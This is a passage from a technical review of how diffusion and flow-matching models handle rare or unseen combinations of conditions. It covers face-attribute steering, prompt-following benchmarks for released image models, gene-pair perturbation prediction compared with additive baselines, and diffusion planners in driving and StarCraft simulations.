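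They tested this on celebrity faces, where gender and hair colour are strongly correlated. About 97% of the blond faces are women's, so a direction for "blond" may also make a face more feminine. The table compares their method with an earlier one that follows the gradients of ready-made classifiers.

| Request | Classifier gradients (%) | Steering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blond man | 46.7 | 68.4 |
| Man, not blond | 89.8 | 98.4 |
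| Blond woman | 72.7 | 80.1 |
| Woman, not blond | 92.2 | 86.4 |

Blond men make up about 1% of the photographs in the CelebA collection, so a gain of 21.7 points is considerable. But the network trained on at least a few blond men and so learned something about the scores near them, which was not the case in the third and fourth Gaussian tests of Soiffer and colleagues. Steering also produced worse images. On gender and hair, the logarithmic distance between real and generated faces, where lower is better, was −2.4 for steering and −3.6 for the gradient method.

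Razafindralambo, Precioso and colleagues (2026), in *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance*, change how often each combination appears instead of requesting one. The user chooses target proportions $p^\star(y)$ for the attributes $y$, and the method reweights the model's distribution:

$$p^\star(x)=p(x)\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\frac{p^\star(y)}{p(y)}$$

A classifier estimates $p(y\mid x)$ from the model's current prediction of the clean image, and the sampler adds the gradient of the logarithm of the sum to the score. This should make rare kinds of images more common without changing how images of each kind look.

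The unguided face model produced mostly young women, and only 4.0% of its faces were older women. Razafindralambo and colleagues set a target in which gender and age were independent, with proportions that implied a share of about 13% for older women. At the nominal strength, the share reached only 7.9%. At three times that strength, it overshot to 20.6%, and the correlation between gender and age went from −0.54 to almost zero. Image quality fell slightly at this higher strength, with FID rising from 22.3 to 23.6.

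In the ratio $p^\star(y)/p(y)$, the denominator is how often the model produces combination $y$. If the model never produces a combination, the ratio is undefined, and no choice of target $p^\star$ can make the model produce it.

### Starting from an example of a missing combination

Wang, Belkin and Wang steered a model trained on ImageNet photographs towards four bird species, three of which are not in ImageNet. On average, a classifier recognised the requested species in 14.1% of the images, compared with 2.2% when they steered with classifier gradients. Among the three absent species, the rate ranged from 2.7% for the fairy tern to 28.1% for the scarlet macaw. Those three are new classes, not new combinations of known labels, and the method needed labelled photographs of each species.

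In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) test combinations that are absent from training. Their coloured digits vary in digit, digit colour and background colour, and the model trained on 120 of the 160 combinations. For faces, they used 74 combinations of 14 attributes and held out 23. The user supplies one image of the missing combination, and the method searches what the model has learned for material that resembles it.

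The procedure adds noise to the user's image at several levels. It then follows the unconditional score uphill from each noised copy to the nearest peak of the noised density. The score is zero at a peak, so rescaling the peak gives the model's estimate of a clean image. At low noise the peaks resemble individual images, and at higher noise they merge into broader types. The procedure fits a Gaussian around each peak, selects the few Gaussians that together best match the user's image pixel by pixel, and multiplies them.

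This construction avoids the noise error described earlier because it multiplies the clean Gaussians before adding noise. The noised product is still a Gaussian, so its score has an exact formula. The sampler uses that score as the conditional part of classifier-free guidance. An optional second stage generates 256 images and uses them to train a small add-on to the network, together with a new label for the combination.

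For each held-out combination, Wang and colleagues compared the generated images with 100 other real images of that combination. The table gives the F1 score as a percentage. The score is high only if the generated images are both realistic (precision) and varied (recall).

| Method | Coloured digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Closest combination from training | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Gaussian around the user's image | 0.0 | 20.2 |
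| Product of discovered Gaussians | 63.0 | 15.6 |
| Product plus extra training | 76.3 | 24.7 |

The gain on digits is large. Most of the held-out digits share two of their three values with many training combinations, so peaks learned in training can supply every part. On faces, the product alone did worse by this measure than sampling around the user's image. Its precision was higher (74.5% against 48.2%) but its recall was lower (9.0% against 13.4%), so its faces were more realistic but less varied. The extra training added about nine points to the product's score, which put the method only 4.5 points ahead of sampling around the user's image.

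The comparison is also easier for the method than a test using labels alone would be. The user's image already shows the digit in the right colours, or the face with the right attributes, so the model does not have to infer what the combination looks like. The scores are based on general image features and do not measure each attribute separately. The method requires an image of the missing combination, so a user who has only the labels cannot use it.

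## Evidence from released image models, biology and decision-making

In most of the experiments above, the researchers knew which combinations the training data lacked because they had removed them. Developers of released image generators train on much larger collections of captioned images, and outsiders cannot list the combinations in them. Studies of gene perturbations and of simulated driving and combat use messier data than coloured shapes but still have a clear record of which combinations the model has seen.

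### Simple prompts for released image models

Text-to-image diffusion models get more than 80% of single-object prompts right on benchmarks such as GenEval, but often fewer than half of the prompts that involve several objects, according to Jeong and colleagues. GenEval uses object detectors to check each image against its prompt. Jeong and colleagues made their own measurements on Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024. Newer models have improved on some simple requests but not on others.

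Sethi and colleagues prompted eight released models for red circles or a red arrow on a white background. The prompts specified a number of circles from one to ten, one of nine positions in the frame, one of six diameters between 10% and 90% of the frame's width, or one of eight compass directions for the arrow. Counts and positions had to match exactly, diameters to within 25% and directions to within 22.5°. The table shows the percentage accuracy of six of the models.

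| Model | Position | Direction | Count | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 klein | 89.4 | 74.4 | 58.0 | 16.7 |
| Shuttle 3 | 61.2 | 31.7 | 49.2 | 16.7 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 32.2 | 35.6 | 41.0 | 20.0 |
| PixArt-Σ | 11.1 | 13.8 | 32.5 | 26.7 |
| PixArt-α | 11.1 | 13.8 | 32.0 | 31.7 |
| HunyuanDiT | 11.1 | 18.1 | 30.0 | 22.8 |

FLUX.2 klein is clearly the best at position and direction, but it gets the count wrong in four out of ten images. The other two models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, scored below 17% on both position and direction. Three models in the table scored 11.1% on position, or one in nine, which is what a model would score by always putting the circle in the same place.

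None of the eight models followed the requested size. Sethi and colleagues estimated chance accuracy by randomly shuffling the requests across the images, and no model's size accuracy was above that level. A model could reach even PixArt-α's 31.7% while ignoring the requested size. If the six diameters are evenly spaced, a model that always drew a circle 60% as wide as the frame would be scored correct on a third of the requests. When the requested diameter rose from 10% to 90% of the frame, the drawn diameter grew by only about 1 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model.

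Captions rarely state an object's width as a share of the picture, so the models may never have learned what such phrases mean. Text encoding is another possible cause, since the Visual Generative Lab's own model lost the order of sizes when it received them as sentences. The probe cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot show why FLUX.2 klein did better than the rest, because the models differ in training data, text encoder, size and architecture.

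A correct image is also ambiguous evidence, because the training data may have contained many similar pictures. Sethi and colleagues raise this objection to benchmarks of released models in general.

### Counting words in captions

Researchers can use public captions to estimate what a model was trained on. Jeong and colleagues did this for numbers of objects, using LAION-2B, a collection of web images and captions used to train many diffusion models. They took a random 5% of the captions that contain a number word and had a language model pick out phrases such as "two dogs" while ignoring prices, dates, measurements and product names. They then ran 830 prompts for each count through Stable Diffusion 3 and counted the objects in the images with an object detector. The model tended to be more accurate on counts that are more frequent in the captions.

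This result is consistent with rare counts being hard because they are rare, but crowding could also produce it. In the skewed datasets that Jeong and colleagues modelled on the LAION pattern, each count is rarer than the one before it. Larger counts also make scenes more crowded, with more chances for objects to merge or disappear. If accuracy fell steadily with the count for that reason alone, its rank correlation with frequency would still be perfect. The detector may also miscount crowded images more often, which would push the correlation in the same direction.

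Separating the two causes requires changing how often a count occurs without changing the scenes. Jeong and colleagues did this in MOSAIC, where skew in the frequency of counts mattered less than the total number of images and how crowded the scenes were. This suggests that the correlation in LAION overstates the effect of rarity, at least for counts that still have thousands of examples. The result is weaker evidence about combinations that occur only a few times or never.

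Caption statistics have other weaknesses as evidence of what a model learned from:

- Captions leave things out. A photograph of three dogs may have the caption "a day at the park", so it adds to the images of three dogs but not to the count of the phrase.
- LAION-2B is only a stand-in for the data that a particular model trained on. Developers filter their data, and some rewrite the captions.
- A search can show that a phrase is missing, but not that the scene is. Bradley's caption search for a cow jumping over a candlestick could not rule out a picture that nobody had described in those words.

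Spatial phrases are also unbalanced in the LAION captions, where "in front of" appears more than ten times as often as "left of" or "right of". Some researchers attribute failures on multi-object prompts to such imbalances, and others to the text encoder. Jeong and colleagues object that neither group controls the training data, so the proposed causes remain untested.

### Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3

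Jeong and colleagues took a released model, the medium version of Stable Diffusion 3, and continued training it on about 1,500 captioned images from SPEC, a benchmark for matching images to text. The images had realistic backgrounds and showed either a given number of objects or objects in a given spatial relation. The training used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network frozen.

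The loss fell for both tasks during training. Accuracy on spatial relations rose while accuracy on counts fell, and changing the training settings did not alter this pattern. A developer who watched only the loss would have concluded that counting was improving.

The test used the training prompts, so the rise in spatial accuracy may partly reflect memorised layouts and is not evidence about new combinations. The fall in counting accuracy is more surprising, because the model got worse on prompts it was trained on. This fall matches the decline in counting on the mid-sized MOSAIC datasets but not the result on the smallest one, which the model memorised. The frozen weights may have prevented such memorisation here.

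### Pairs of gene perturbations

Biologists can switch genes on or off with CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, and then measure the expression (activity) of thousands of other genes in each cell. The condition is the set of genes they perturb. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs. A model that predicted the effect of perturbing a pair from experiments that perturb one gene at a time would save a lot of laboratory work.

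Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models on this task. They used a 2019 experiment in which Norman and colleagues raised the activity of 100 genes singly, and of 124 pairs of these genes, in a line of human leukaemia cells. The 124 pairs are 2.5% of the 4,950 possible. The models trained on all the single perturbations and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62. The researchers repeated this with five random splits.

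They compared the models with two deliberately simple rules. One always predicts no change from untreated cells. The other, the additive baseline, adds the two separate effects:

$$\hat y_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_\varnothing$$

Here $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the average log expression levels after each single perturbation, and $y_\varnothing$ is the average in untreated cells. If a gene's level is 2 in untreated cells, 3 after perturbing $A$ and 2.5 after perturbing $B$, the additive baseline predicts $3 + 2.5 - 2 = 3.5$ for the pair. It uses no data on pairs. The formula resembles the reference-cell identity that Soiffer and colleagues derive from causal assumptions, but it combines averages rather than whole distributions.

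All seven models had a substantially higher error than the additive baseline. This held for several measures of error and several choices of genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check the code. The developers of one model, CPA, sent a correction, but the corrected version did worse, so the published results use the original.

The additive baseline is hard to beat because the effects mostly add. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues looked for genetic interactions, where a gene's response to a pair differed from the sum by more than noise would explain. They found 5,035 among 124,000 measurements, about 4%. In most of these, the joint effect was smaller than the sum, which they call buffering. Synergistic interactions, where it was larger, were about a quarter as common.

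A more complex model could be worth using if it predicted those exceptions, but none of the seven found them better than the rule that predicts no change. That rule differs most from the additive prediction for genes with the largest single effects, so it flags those genes as exceptions. Some of these guesses are probably right because of buffering. The deep models predicted mainly buffering; they rarely predicted synergy, and even more rarely predicted it correctly.

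Several of the models hardly responded to the condition. Three of them (scGPT, UCE and scBERT) predicted the same expression level for most genes whatever the perturbation. GEARS and scFoundation did change their predictions, but by much less than the real measurements changed. Such a model can fit the data acceptably because most genes change little, but it has not learned how the perturbations differ.

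### Which of the tested models are generative

These results bear only indirectly on diffusion models. *DRIFT* (Bounoua, Franzese and Michiardi, 2026) sorts the field's methods by design and classes only one of the seven, CPA, as generative. CPA is an autoencoder, which compresses each cell into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the cell from it. GEARS passes information along a graph of related genes. The other five are foundation models, which train first on large collections of unperturbed cells. Three of them were not built for this task.

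Other groups confirmed that simple rules are hard to beat. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, report that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep-learning models. In *Systema* (2025), averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets. One of these averages, the matching mean, predicts the effect of a gene pair by averaging the two single-gene profiles, so its predicted change is exactly half the change predicted by the additive rule. Correlation between predicted and real changes ignores scale, so the two rules get the same score even though their errors differ.

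Flow-matching models came later and do better. *scDFM* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to turn noise into the expression profile of a perturbed cell, given untreated cells and the perturbed genes. An extra loss term compares the whole set of generated cells with the real set. The model trained on all of Norman's single-gene perturbations and some of the pairs, and was scored on 1,000 highly variable genes in the remaining pairs. The last column compares the order of the predicted and measured changes, using only genes that changed significantly.

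| Model | Type | Squared error | Correlation of changes | Rank correlation, changed genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive baseline | Sum of single effects | 0.00448 | 0.902 | 0.556 |
| scGPT | Foundation model | 0.01349 | 0.530 | 0.000 |
| Geneformer | Foundation model | 0.00410 | 0.773 | 0.374 |
| GEARS | Graph-based | 0.01387 | 0.742 | 0.562 |
| CPA | Generative (autoencoder) | 0.03435 | 0.385 | 0.071 |
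| CellFlow | Generative (flow matching) | 0.00392 | 0.868 | 0.550 |
| scDFM | Generative (flow matching) | 0.00315 | 0.885 | 0.571 |

scDFM's squared error is 30% lower than that of the additive baseline, but its predicted changes correlate less well with the real ones. A model that had learned to shrink the sum slightly would show this pattern, since buffering is the most common interaction and shrinking lowers the error without improving the correlation. Multiplying the additive prediction by a constant such as 0.8 would test this cheaply. Yu and colleagues did not include that baseline, so it is unclear how much scDFM has learned about particular pairs.

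DRIFT, from September 2026, divides its description of a cell into a part that the perturbation changes and a part that it leaves alone, and applies flow matching only to the first. On 32 unseen pairs from Norman's data it was best on all nine measures, with a squared error of 0.0057 against 0.0091 for the next best model. The comparison has no additive baseline. It includes a linear model, but that model's predicted changes had a correlation of only 0.62 with the real ones, far below what the additive rule achieved in the scDFM tests.

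The two papers' figures are also on different scales. CellFlow's squared error is 0.0114 in one and 0.0039 in the other, so comparing figures across the papers can't establish whether DRIFT beats the additive rule.

Both papers also test pairs of drugs, but this evidence is more limited. The models trained on 24 of the dataset's 31 drug conditions and predicted the other seven. scDFM's squared error was 0.0028, not meaningfully different from CPA's 0.0029. Bounoua and colleagues report 0.0019 for DRIFT. Neither comparison includes an additive baseline for drugs.

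Li, You and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*. They tested 13 models on 25 datasets, and used four of the datasets to test predictions for gene pairs. They grouped the unseen pairs by whether the training data included both genes individually, only one, or neither. Most models did better when the training data included more of the pair's genes. When it included one or both, the additive and linear baselines often beat the more complex models.

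The ranking changed when Li and colleagues tested how well the models identified genes that respond significantly to a perturbation. PerturbNet, a generative model built on a variational autoencoder, was clearly the best, while most other models struggled to identify any such genes. The significance test requires realistic variation between cells as well as a correct average, and models that reproduce only the average profile make the cells too alike. Generative models have an advantage here because they predict a whole population of cells.

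The choice of measure can also hide failure completely. For perturbations of single genes not seen in training, the correlation between predicted and measured expression exceeded 0.95 on most datasets for every model. Most genes barely respond to a perturbation, so even a copy of the untreated cells would score well. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, concludes that it is still unclear whether foundation models outperform simple baselines, because foundation models do better on some measures in newer benchmarks.

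### Mixed traffic

Decision-making agents also encounter combinations they have not seen. A self-driving car, for example, may have learned to handle cars and bicycles separately, but never both at once. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in simulations where the test situations combine known elements in new ways.

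Duan and colleagues compare a conditional diffusion model with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate a value, the total future reward to expect from a situation, and use it to choose or improve actions. They argue that these estimates are unreliable for unseen combinations. In their driving test, the CQL method predicted about the same future reward in mixed traffic as in familiar traffic, which suggests that it had memorised its values.

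The diffusion model learns by behaviour cloning, which means it trains on recordings of successful behaviour and uses no rewards. It learns to generate a short sequence of future situations and actions. The condition is the type of each element present, such as car or bicycle. At each moment the model generates a plan from the current situation, the agent carries out the first action, and the model plans again.

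In the driving test, the agent steers a car through a roundabout with four other vehicles. During training these are either all cars or all bicycles, and the test mixes the two. Training therefore covers two of the 16 possible combinations. An additive model could generalize from those two to the mixtures only if replacing any one of the four cars with a bicycle had the same effect. The table gives the results in mixed traffic, with standard deviations over three seeds.

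| Method | Parameters | Crashes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 75,000 | 37.7 ± 0.5 | 7.50 |
| Behaviour cloning, large network | 13.9 million | 37.3 ± 4.0 | 7.71 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 149,000 | 36.0 ± 5.7 | 8.19 |
| Conditional diffusion | 13.5 million | 20.0 ± 2.5 | 8.81 |

The diffusion model crashed a little over half as often as PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that also relies on value estimates. The results for the large behaviour-cloning network show that size alone does not explain the difference, although Duan and colleagues did not test a larger PPO network.

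The results in the table also cast doubt on the paper's explanation of why reinforcement learning failed. Ordinary behaviour cloning doesn't estimate values, yet it crashed as often as PPO. The diffusion model's advantage therefore seems to come from something specific to that model, such as planning several steps ahead or the way it receives the vehicle types, rather than from avoiding value estimates.

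Another difference is that the diffusion model learned from 320,000 recordings of two PPO agents, one trained only among cars and the other only among bicycles, whereas the PPO agent in the table had to learn both kinds of traffic.

### Mixed teams

The other main test uses the combat game StarCraft, with teams of two, three or five units on each side and three types of unit. In the harder version, each training team consists of a single type, and the test teams are random mixtures. Duan and colleagues let the diffusion model control one unit, while MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, controlled the rest. The table gives the percentage of games won with mixed teams, along with MAPPO's result on single-type teams for comparison.

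| Team size | MAPPO, single type | MAPPO | Behaviour cloning | Diffusion without unit types | Diffusion, types appended | Diffusion, types through attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 44 | 40 | 29 | 43 | 41 |
| 3 | 63 | 42 | 40 | 28 | 44 | 49 |
| 5 | 58 | 26 | 28 | 27 | 32 | 30 |

The last two columns differ in how the network receives the unit types. One adds them to the input that also carries the noise level, and the other lets each layer look them up. Without the types, the model did much worse in the smaller teams.

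The gain over MAPPO is convincing only for teams of three, where it is 7 points with standard errors of 2 points on each figure. For teams of five it is 4 to 6 points with standard errors of 4 to 5, so it could be chance. Duan and colleagues report the gain for teams of five as 23%, which is the relative improvement from 26% to 32% with the better of the two designs. There was no gain for teams of two. Duan and colleagues suggest that unseen combinations do little harm there because so few exist, but MAPPO's win rate still fell from 64% to 44%, about the same proportional drop as in teams of three.

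Results got worse when the diffusion model controlled more than one unit, because the MAPPO units had learned to cooperate and the separately planned units disrupted that cooperation.

Duan and colleagues also offer a theorem on why diffusion models should cope with unseen combinations. It assumes that all valid combinations lie on a flat surface, and it puts a lower limit on the probability density that the model assigns to any situation. The limit falls quickly with distance from that surface. A positive density is a weak guarantee, since any sampler that adds Gaussian noise at its last step gives some density to everything. The theorem also does not show that the planned action is good, and they acknowledge that their trained model need not satisfy its assumptions.

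The method also takes a lot of computation. For teams of five, the diffusion model took 98 hours to train, compared with 9 for MAPPO, and the agent has to rerun the whole denoising process for every action.
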